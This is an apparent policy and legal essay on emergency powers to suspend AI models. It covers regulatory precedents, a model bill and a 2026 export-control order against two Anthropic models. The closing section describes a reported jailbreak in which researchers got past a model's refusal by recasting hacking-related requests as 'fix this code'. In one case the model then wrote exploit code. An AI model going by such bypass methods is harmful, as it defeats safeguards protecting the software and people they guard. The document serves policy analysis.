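The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) works under shorter limits. It may suspend trading in one company's shares for up to ten business days. In a wider emergency, such as sudden and excessive price swings, it may impose new trading rules for ten business days. It may extend those rules to a total of up to 30 calendar days if it finds the emergency continues. In September 2008 it banned short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, in the shares of about 800 financial companies. The ban lasted less than three weeks.

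The SEC got around the ten-day limit by issuing consecutive orders that suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, a mining company, from April 1975 to May 1976. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension based on the same circumstances. Like the Wisconsin court in *Fabick*, the justices inferred a bar on renewal from a time limit that would otherwise have meant little. An AI company facing repeated suspensions could cite both cases unless the statute expressly allowed renewal, as the FRONTIER Act would.

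| Power | Trigger | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA grounding order | The Administrator's opinion that an air-safety emergency requires immediate action | None | Appeals court, on a petition filed within 60 days |
| FAA action against a certificate | An emergency that requires the order to take effect immediately | Board decides the appeal within 60 days | Ruling on the emergency within five days of a petition |
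| Surface mine cessation | Imminent danger to the public, or significant imminent environmental harm | 30 days without a hearing near the mine | Decision on temporary relief within five days |
| Pesticide emergency suspension | Imminent hazard, and no time for a hearing first | 90 days unless EPA starts cancellation | Hearing starts within five days of a request; immediate access to a district court |
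| Drug suspension | Imminent hazard to public health | No fixed limit | Expedited hearing |
| SEC emergency order | Major market disturbance, or a substantial threat of one | Ten business days, or 30 calendar days if extended | Appeals court |

### When the hearing can come afterwards

Due process normally requires the government to give an owner a hearing before taking property. The Supreme Court accepted an exception for emergencies in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they believed had rotted, and when the warehouse refused to hand them over, the city blocked its business. The company argued that poultry in cold storage could wait for a hearing. The Court held that the city could destroy bad food at once because the owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove the food was unfit.

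Courts now use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process is due. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without an oral hearing. The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Eldridge lost, even though a final decision on his benefits could take more than a year. The Court thought medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, and he had been able to reply in writing before the payments stopped.

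The immediate cessation orders in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) are closer to an AI emergency order. Coal producers challenged them, and a district court agreed that the criteria were too loose and the five-day wait for relief too long. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that protecting public health and safety justified acting before a hearing, that the Act's definitions were specific enough to limit mistakes, and that operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The Court said that inspectors' occasional mistakes did not make the procedure itself unconstitutional.

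An agency that suspends someone before a hearing must guarantee a prompt one afterward. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him first but ruled against it because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing, so he could serve the whole suspension before anyone decided his case. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a procedure that could take 90 days to review the suspension of a bank officer whom a grand jury had already indicted. The permissible delay seems to depend on how reliable the first decision was.

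A specific standard and quick review clearly help a fast emergency order survive in court, but they are neither always necessary nor always enough. Chicago's warehouse could get review only through an ordinary lawsuit. The FAA's power to ground aircraft has a vague trigger and slow review, but a court might still uphold a grounding after two similar crashes.

EPA's 1986 emergency suspension of dinoseb, another weedkiller, failed in court despite quick review. Growers in the Pacific Northwest persuaded a district court to let them keep using it under strict conditions. An appeals court agreed that EPA should have considered the effect on local farming, even though the losses seemed small nationally. By analogy, a regulator that suspended an AI model without finding out who depended on it could lose in court even if it had good evidence of danger.

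The judge in *Dow* upheld EPA's order partly out of deference to the agency's reading of "emergency", which the statute does not define. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, which is another reason to define the term in an AI statute.

### Applying the test to a hosted model

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls due process concerns "negligible" for a system that requires government approval before a company develops or releases a model. Shutting down a model already in use is harder to defend, because the company has customers and contracts to lose. The paper advises lawmakers to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. An emergency law could do this by stating that any right to operate a model is subject to temporary suspension on specified grounds.

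The private interest in keeping a hosted model running is large. Eldridge could recover his missed payments if he won, but a company cannot recover customers who have moved to a competitor. Its users are harmed too, and they may have no right to take part in the hearing. But a suspension leaves the weights intact, so the company can restart the service when the order ends. A mistaken suspension is therefore much easier to correct than mistaken destruction of the poultry would have been.

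The risk of error depends on the evidence. Logs showing that a model is carrying out an attack are fairly reliable. A tip that someone might misuse the model, like the one that apparently prompted the June 2026 order, is much less reliable. The developer can often add useful information within hours, such as whether a reported flaw still works or whether a filter would stop it. Unless harm is already happening, a regulator should usually be able to hold a short call with the company's engineers before issuing an order.

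The government's interest is strongest when the harm would be severe, fast and irreversible. The government must also have a reason to act immediately. If a narrower restriction would contain the danger for a week, the government has less reason to impose a full shutdown before hearing from the company.

Some invented figures show how much quick review changes the balance. Suppose a shutdown costs $20 million a day, and a two-day exchange of evidence beforehand would prevent a mistaken order in 15 cases out of 100:

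| | Mistakes last 30 days | A judge corrects the same mistakes in five days |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each mistaken order | $600 million | $100 million |
| Average saving per case from hearing the company first | $90 million | $15 million |
| Chance of an $18 billion disaster in the two days that would justify acting first | above 0.5% | above about 0.08% |

If review is slow, the government needs a one-in-200 chance of disaster within two days to justify skipping the exchange, but about one in 1,200 is enough if a court rules in five days. A regulator that wants to act before a hearing therefore has good reason to support fast review of its own orders. But the judge must be able to correct the regulator's mistakes, and many of them would survive under the standard in *Dow*.

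### Why some powers go unused

The DCPA order was EPA's first emergency pesticide suspension in almost 40 years. Farmworkers and unions had predicted something like this gap when they warned the Supreme Court that the dinoseb ruling would "inhibit the Agency from using its emergency powers at all". The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* called the prediction speculative, though it admitted that the ruling might sometimes discourage an order.

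The prediction seems accurate in hindsight, but the ruling is only part of the explanation. Hornstein (1993), in *Regulating Pesticides*, blamed the procedure. Formal cancellation hearings had averaged more than 1,000 days, and EPA could not suspend a pesticide without starting a cancellation at the same time, so even a temporary order committed its staff to a long proceeding. Congress relaxed that rule for emergency orders in 1996 by giving EPA 90 days to start the cancellation, but EPA did not issue another emergency order until 28 years later.

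The need to weigh benefits probably also slows EPA down. For DCPA, it examined the effect on growers crop by crop and found, for example, that bok choy and kale growers had fewer alternatives than broccoli growers. This analysis improves the decision but is hard to do quickly. An AI regulator could prepare by requiring developers to keep a current list of hospitals, utilities and other critical users, so that it knows who they are before a shutdown.

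An unused power can still have an effect. Four companies with dinoseb registrations asked for a hearing but withdrew their requests within two weeks, and AMVAC gave up DCPA soon after EPA acted. Other companies may have changed their products to avoid an order. The number of orders does not show how often companies did this, or how often EPA left a dangerous pesticide on the market because an order seemed too difficult.

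Agencies seem to use these powers more readily when each order has a small effect. The SEC suspends trading in individual shares fairly routinely, and inspectors can close part of a mine without affecting the rest of the industry. Grounding a type of airliner or withdrawing a widely used drug provokes opposition well beyond the manufacturer. Suspending a leading AI model would be much more like grounding a type of airliner, so the first official with the power to do it may well hesitate for too long.

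Lawmakers could reduce that hesitation by authorising brief, limited orders, which are easier to defend than a shutdown. They could also let outsiders petition for an order and require a written answer by a deadline, which would at least force a decision. The mining law goes further and requires the inspector to act once the finding is made. A similar rule for AI would be risky unless the required finding were very precise, because every doubtful test result would lead to a dispute about whether the government had to shut the model down.

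### What AI regulators lack

The older agencies had better measurements than AI regulators have. EPA could compare an estimated exposure with a dose that had caused changes in rats. Both numbers were uncertain, but toxicologists had established methods for producing and criticising them. When testers check whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon, the result depends on the questions they ask, the tools the model has and how hard they try. There is no agreed score above which a model becomes an imminent hazard.

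Investigators of the 737 MAX also had two wrecks, flight data and decades of experience with how aircraft fail. An AI regulator may have to act before the first accident, on a danger that nobody has seen outside a laboratory, because waiting for a second accident may be too late. A grounded aircraft stays the same while engineers examine it, but a company can change a hosted model several times in a week. By the time of a hearing, the version under review may no longer be in use.

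The analogy also has a legal weakness. A pesticide needs a registration and an aircraft needs a certificate, so the company has already accepted that it must show its product is safe, and the government can suspend its permission when the evidence changes. US law requires no general federal licence to run an AI model, so a regulator may not examine one until it is considering an emergency order. The regulator would then have to gather its evidence and make its case during the emergency.

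An emergency power over AI could still be lawful, because *Dow* and *Hodel* both allow for mistakes and incomplete evidence, but the standard for using it would be harder to write. A mining inspector can look at a slope above a house and judge whether a sensible person would stay there. For AI, a law could instead list observable events, such as a model copying itself to outside computers without permission, or independent testers reproducing a specified weapons capability. Judges could check whether a listed event had occurred, but the list would miss dangers nobody had thought to include.

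## The Center for AI Policy's model bill: the broadest set of emergency powers

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, offered Congress a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, that would have created a regulator to license frontier models. A regulator that had licensed a model would already know a good deal about it when an emergency began. The bill would also have let officials halt the whole frontier AI industry at once, whereas the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes orders against a single developer's model.

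The group posted a first version of the bill in March 2024. *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) linked the bill to an action plan by Gladstone AI, a consulting firm that had contacted more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI labs. The group announced the bill that April in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued there that the government had to be ready to "intervene rapidly" because AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with the danger themselves.

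The new agency would be called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its administrator with the Senate's consent, and nobody senior could own AI shares or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years. *RTFB* (2024), a section-by-section reading by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who broadly supports the bill, describes four tiers of AI system. Developers of systems in the lowest tier would have no duties. The second tier would initially cover models trained with at least 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Their developers would have to test them monthly and stop training if they scored 80% on any of the specified benchmarks. Models in the third tier would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. The agency would pick three judges at random from its own panel to decide each application within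 60 days. It would define the fourth tier later, for systems so dangerous that Mowshowitz expects none to qualify for deployment soon.

The permits would make an emergency easier to handle. An applicant for a training permit has to explain how it would halt training if the model developed unexpected abilities, and an applicant for a deployment permit has to explain how it would shut the model down.

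### Two triggers and a dispute over dates

Section 16 of the bill contains the emergency powers. The president can declare an emergency over a national security risk related to AI (a declared-emergency trigger). The administrator can also act first on his or her own finding (an agency-determined trigger).

According to Mowshowitz, a presidential emergency under the bill could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. The National Emergencies Act also sets a first period of one year, but it lets the president renew the emergency with a notice. Under the bill, the emergency would end if Congress did nothing. A year is still a long time to wait for a vote in Congress, about twelve times as long as the Civil Contingencies Act allows British ministers.

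Sources disagree about how long an emergency declared by the administrator alone could last. Neil Chilson, then head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the administrator could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months "on his own authority". Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval.

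Both figures could come from the same provision if an approved order can last up to six months and must be approved within two months, though neither man says so. Green-Lowe's figure is probably the better one for how long an administrator can act alone, since his organisation drafted the bill and he was correcting that very claim. If the president's year began only after the administrator's two months, a developer could be offline for 14 months before Congress had to vote, or 18 months if the administrator had six.

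Either limit would mean little without a ban on renewing the order, but Green-Lowe, Chilson and Mowshowitz do not discuss whether a second order could rest on the same or similar facts.

The bill's treatment of ordinary rules suggests how easily an official could evade a weak ban on repeating emergency orders. When Congress disapproves a federal agency's rule, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same". The model bill would treat a new rule as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a rule for models trained with 10²⁵ operations, the agency could reissue it with a stricter threshold of 8 × 10²⁴. Mowshowitz, who defends most of the bill, thought Chilson was right about this provision and wanted it removed. If the same test applied to emergency orders, an administrator could repeat a suspension by adding 20%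 more computers to it.

### What the government could order

Once the president declares an emergency, the government can suspend permits, stop work related to frontier AI and require safety precautions. It can also seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. Chilson adds that the administrator could destroy hardware and software, post guards to remove people from buildings, and call on the FBI and federal marshals for help. He says seizure and destruction require the president's declaration, and that without it the administrator can order only a shutdown. This division is sensible because a shutdown is easier to undo.

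A catch-all clause at the end of the list permits "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the administrator "deems necessary" against an imminent major security risk. The clause is useful because nobody drafting a law in 2024 could have foreseen every way of containing a dangerous model. The right measure might be as modest as making cloud companies cancel one set of passwords.

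The words "deems necessary" make the clause hard to challenge, because a company would have to show that the administrator did not believe the measure was necessary, or had no basis for believing it. The company's better argument is that a measure is not "consistent with this statutory scheme". Courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed items. On that reading, the clause would cover cancelling passwords but probably not taking over a company's board.

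The major questions doctrine could narrow the clause further. The drafters anticipated this and included a statement that Congress intends to delegate authority over AI risks, using "any and all of the methods described in this Act". That statement helps with seizure and moratoria, which the bill names, more than with the catch-all, which exists to allow methods the bill does not describe. The drafters also added that courts should interpret the Act broadly, but the three justices who relied on the doctrine in *Learning Resources* might want something more specific. A catch-all limited to measures no more severe than those listed would lose little and be easier to defend.

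### Prison for defying an order

Anyone who ignores an emergency order and fails to take what steps they can to comply commits a felony, which Mowshowitz says carries a sentence of 10 to 25 years. The same range applies to people who train a model after the agency has refused a permit, or who knowingly lie on an application. Using or improving a frontier model without having applied is only a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in jail. Mowshowitz disliked that this gives people a reason not to apply.

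He thought the felony penalties were probably about right, because the government would have to prove that the person knew what they were doing. But the penalties would change how companies contest an order, because an engineer who believed an order was a mistake would take an enormous risk by keeping the model running while lawyers argued. Nearly everyone would comply first and sue afterwards, as Dow did over its weedkillers. Suing afterwards works for a suspension but not for an order to destroy the weights, so a judge should approve destruction in advance.

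Chilson objects that agency employees could also face prosecution for "willfully and intentionally" refusing to perform their duties under the bill. The threat of prosecution might counter the hesitation that has kept some older emergency powers unused for decades, but it might also deter employees from refusing orders they think are unlawful.

### Prior restraint

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" on the day it came out. A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are more hostile to it than to almost any other limit on speech. Mowshowitz replied that such critics call nearly every bill unconstitutional, so he learns little from the warning. His reply is about the critics and doesn't settle whether the bill is constitutional.

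The answer depends partly on which parts of a model count as speech. Mark and Scher start from *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish and teach it, but federal rules required a licence. A district court held that the code was speech. An appeals court agreed about source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but did not extend that holding to object code, which only a machine reads. *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. Later courts have looked at how much a program communicates and how much it simply performs a function.

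By this reasoning, training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write them in Python, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Weights are more like object code, since they consist of up to trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody discusses those numbers one by one. Critics of regulation answer that a language model's function is to produce language, so its function cannot be separated from its expression.

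Outputs have a better claim to protection as speech. Mark and Scher think courts will probably treat text that a person creates with a model as that person's own speech, even if the model garbles what the person meant. Readers also have rights, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. Mark and Scher doubt that a court would recognise the model itself as a speaker. The legal scholar Peter Salib goes further and argues that AI outputs are not protected speech.

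The government could therefore argue that it is seizing only weights, and that nobody has a right to speak with them. This argument seems weaker than it first appears. Ink and paper aren't speech either, but in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' use of them. If seizing the weights deprives users of their outputs, a judge may well consider that effect.

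The measures in the bill run different risks:

| Measure | What it stops | Likely First Amendment difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on hardware | Access to chips | Small, since hardware is not speech |
| Seizure of weights | Possession of the files, and any service that depends on them | Small for the files, larger for the users' outputs |
| Suspension of a hosted model | Customers' use of the model to write and read | Moderate, depending on the reason for the order and how soon a judge reviews it |
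| Halt to all frontier AI work, including publication | Papers and source code as well as products | Severe |

The last row comes closest to a classic prior restraint, which is a direct ban on publishing. Courts presume that such a ban is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher apply this test to proposals to classify AI research. A moratorium that stopped scientists from publishing would also have to meet it, which would be difficult because few of the papers it covered could pose an immediate threat. The drafters could avoid most of this problem by limiting "actions related to frontier AI" to training and running models.

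A permit requirement is an administrative prior restraint, which courts accept more readily if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Mark and Scher expect approval rules for AI releases could survive as restraints of this kind. An administrator's shutdown that lasted two months before a judge reviewed it would be harder to defend if a court regarded it as a restraint on speech. Requiring the agency to file its evidence in court within a few days would remove much of that legal risk.

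The reason for an order may matter more than the measure it imposes. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place. The state was acting against the prostitution, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. An order against a model that was breaking into hospital computers would be similar, but officials who shut a model down because they disliked its answers about an election would be acting against speech. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that companies whose products create expressive content are especially exposed to political retaliation. A broad trigger makes retaliation easier to disguise, so the official should have to state the specific harmful act or capability behind the order.

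Duffield's charge therefore seems too broad. It is a serious objection to a moratorium on research and has some force against a long suspension without a judge, but very little against limits on chips.

### Chilson's other criticisms

Chilson also claimed that the bill would govern harmless systems such as weather forecasting. Green-Lowe answered that it explicitly exempts them. Mowshowitz describes a fast-track form of under two pages for weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and other specialised tools, which would be a small burden but not a complete exemption.

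They also disagreed about open models. Chilson wrote that open-source projects would have to identify and track all their users. Green-Lowe replied that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but this does not answer the point about tracking. Mowshowitz, who sympathises with the bill, thinks an open-weight model in the third tier would fail five of the eight considerations for a deployment permit, because its developer could not trace the users, control later changes or shut the model down. He concludes that the bill would in effect ban such models, and he approves. Chilson's practical concern was therefore sound. The strictness makes some sense for emergencies, because no order can retrieve weights that the public already has.

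A broader complaint is that the bill makes rules easier to tighten than to loosen. To weaken a stricter rule, a court would need clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the administrator had exceeded their authority. The administrator could also skip the usual 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect. Mowshowitz points out that Congress could still disapprove the rule, but by then it would be in force. An administrator might impose a two-month shutdown and use the time to write a permanent rule with the same effect. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *RTFB* counted at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal law and thought that enacting them together would do more harm than good. Another wanted stronger penalties and a stricter approach to dangerous open models.

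Jules Robins, the only other person who answered Mowshowitz's public request to read the bill, worried that its checks might stop officials from acting. Robins also noticed that the bill relies heavily on top officials who believe in its purpose. A reluctant administrator might never use the emergency powers, while a zealous one would meet few obstacles for the first two months.

### The severability clause

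Most large statutes contain a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. The model bill's clause begins with a warning that even a short interruption in enforcement "could allow for catastrophic harm". It keeps the rest of the Act in force unless that would be counterproductive for reducing major security risks. It also calls for courts to amend an unconstitutional part instead of striking it out, to reduce those risks as far as the Constitution permits.

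Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, read this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz had the same first impression but changed his mind. Under the clause, a court can still find parts of the Act unconstitutional, and it can strike down more than a standard clause would allow if the remaining fragments would do harm. Mowshowitz also thought it sensible for Congress to invite judges to repair a law in line with its purpose.

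Mittelsteadt's reading goes too far, since the clause expressly defers to the Constitution. But judges usually refuse to rewrite statutes, because that is the legislature's job, so they might not do it here even though the clause invites them to.

The clause has another weakness that matters more for emergencies. In *Chadha*, the Attorney General's power survived after the Court struck down Congress's veto over it. Under the model bill, judges would decide what survives by asking what reduces security risks, and a limit on emergency power will rarely pass that test. If a court found a fault in one of the bill's time limits, the clause would favor keeping the power and dropping the limit. A safer clause would end the power whenever a court struck down its main safeguard.

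### The 2025 version and what became of the proposal

The bill had no sponsor in Congress when Chilson wrote about it in 2024. That July, in *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), the group acknowledged a "difficult legislative environment" and made narrower requests on cybersecurity, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers.

The Center for AI Policy (2025) returned to the larger idea in April 2025 with the Responsible AI Act, which it presented as a framework for only the largest general-purpose systems. Developers who spend less than $1 billion on training are exempt, as are those who make narrow tools. The exemptions answer much of the complaint about weather models, but a developer could spend $900 million on a model with dangerous abilities and remain exempt. Spending is easy to verify but becomes a poorer guide to danger as training gets cheaper.

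Private auditors would examine a model before its developer could get a deployment permit. An agency called the Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand more safeguards. The emergency powers remain, with specific procedures for intervention and a promise to compensate innocent parties. Those parties would presumably include a hospital that lost an AI service through a mistaken order, but it is less clear whether they would include a careful developer whose model turned out to be dangerous anyway. Compensation makes the government bear some of the cost of a false alarm, which should encourage it to choose a narrower order where one would work.

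In *Model Legislation* (2025), the group conceded that the new version was "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but called it roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. It invited congressional offices to use any part of the bill without credit, and offered three smaller policies to anyone who found the whole bill too much.

One reason the bill has not been taken up may be that it creates a new agency. Mowshowitz showed the 2024 text to an acquaintance who works in politics on other subjects. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted but thought its biggest mistake was creating a separate agency, because an existing one could start work and enforce the rules sooner. An emergency could easily occur while a new agency was still hiring. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem by giving its emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce.

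### If no such law exists

Mowshowitz's main defense of the emergency section is that, without it, a president who believed an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe would use whatever legal authority was available, and nobody would expect him or her to wait for Congress to pass a law. He prefers an open power with known limits to one that officials improvise under another name. He dislikes states of emergency and accepts that governments invent them to escape ordinary law, but he thinks it would be "rather insane" for a president to have no means of stopping a dangerous project.

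Events in 2026 supported his prediction. According to the Cato Institute, the White House had set up an evaluation process for frontier models that was supposed to be voluntary and not read as a licensing scheme. It then used export controls for its June order against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, usually on the opposite political side from Cato, called this use of export controls unprecedented and saw it as an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

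But his conclusion does not quite follow, because a president who has a purpose-built power with a deadline may still prefer an older one without a deadline. Congress addressed a similar problem in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which made specified laws the "exclusive means" of wiretapping for intelligence purposes. An AI emergency law would need a comparable provision barring the president from using export controls or sanctions to shut down a domestic developer's model on grounds the new law covers.

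## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. The controls lasted 18 days.

### From release to reinstatement

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

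A company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and nobody had objected. On the night of 11 June, Amazon told officials that it had found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. The source said officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

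Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including foreign staff in its American offices. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

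Anthropic shut out all users because it could not check their nationality, and officials may have wanted that result. *The Once and Future Fable* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials meant to force a full takedown. If so, their only reason for limiting the order to foreigners was to fit it into export law.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5, the public version, stayed offline pending a fix, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first, though only to a vetted group.

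The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. In return, the company had promised to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. He also announced that his department had helped to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, 2026, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), although no federal law required Anthropic to get approval.

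### The legal machinery

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter relied on a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence.

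Under that regulation, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security may tell a company "by specific notice" that it needs a licence for particular exports if the bureau sees an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It binds only the company that receives it, takes effect at once and needs no public rulemaking. The bureau has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national. The order thus covered private users in Britain and Canada, although the regulation concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries.

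The letter could also apply to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents but still covers, for example, an engineer on a work visa.

This assumes that using a model counts as exporting it, which is doubtful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but for a hosted model a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Some answers might also count, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberattack could meet that definition. That would justify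 blocking dangerous answers, but the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work to justify blocking the whole model.

The letter seems to have been aimed at all access. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

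The government's best reply is that access might give away the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer is probably not a release of technology just because a rival could use it for distillation.

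Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. If he was right, Anthropic could have kept serving customers from its American servers. Mowshowitz reads the law similarly but thought it would be "utterly insane" for the company to try, because that meant defying a hostile White House. An emergency order with a weak legal basis can therefore work for weeks if the company fears the penalties more than the shutdown.

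### Who could review the order

A company harmed by a federal agency's decision can usually ask a court to set the decision aside as arbitrary. Most export-control decisions can't be challenged this way, because the U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure* exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's main provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review.

Export law offers an internal appeal instead. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, a person directly harmed by the bureau's action can, with some exceptions, ask its under secretary to reconsider. The bureau must receive the appeal within 45 days of the notice. The under secretary works for the Commerce Secretary, who personally signed this notice.

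Courts can still hear a claim that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The first such claim came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models and has developers in Canada. It sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order and invoking the major questions doctrine. The government lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for a court to block.

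Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) suggests that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation. That may be true for a company whose chief executive can reach cabinet members, but Legion was not part of those talks. Neither Anthropic nor its customers had a quick outside review like the one pilots get when they lose a certificate.

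### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House "AI czar", gave the government's side on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports him as saying that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused, so they "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks argued that a bypass letting someone operate a cyberweapon was serious by any definition.

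Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had revealed a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

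The outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said its researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. According to the think tank CEPA (2026), the researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added code in which they had planted flaws, and asked three models to review it for security problems. Fable refused, but the researchers got around the refusal by asking the models to "fix this code". Moussouris received the report from Anthropic, so she is not fully independent, but Mowshowitz had seen nobody claim that she was wrong.

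The government's concern could still have been reasonable, because a safeguard that fails on a harmless task may also fail on a harmful one. Mowshowitz proposes testing this on real, unpatched software in which Mythos found a flaw that weaker models miss, to see whether the same trick makes Fable find it. The test would probably take days, so officials could have asked for it before keeping the models offline for weeks.

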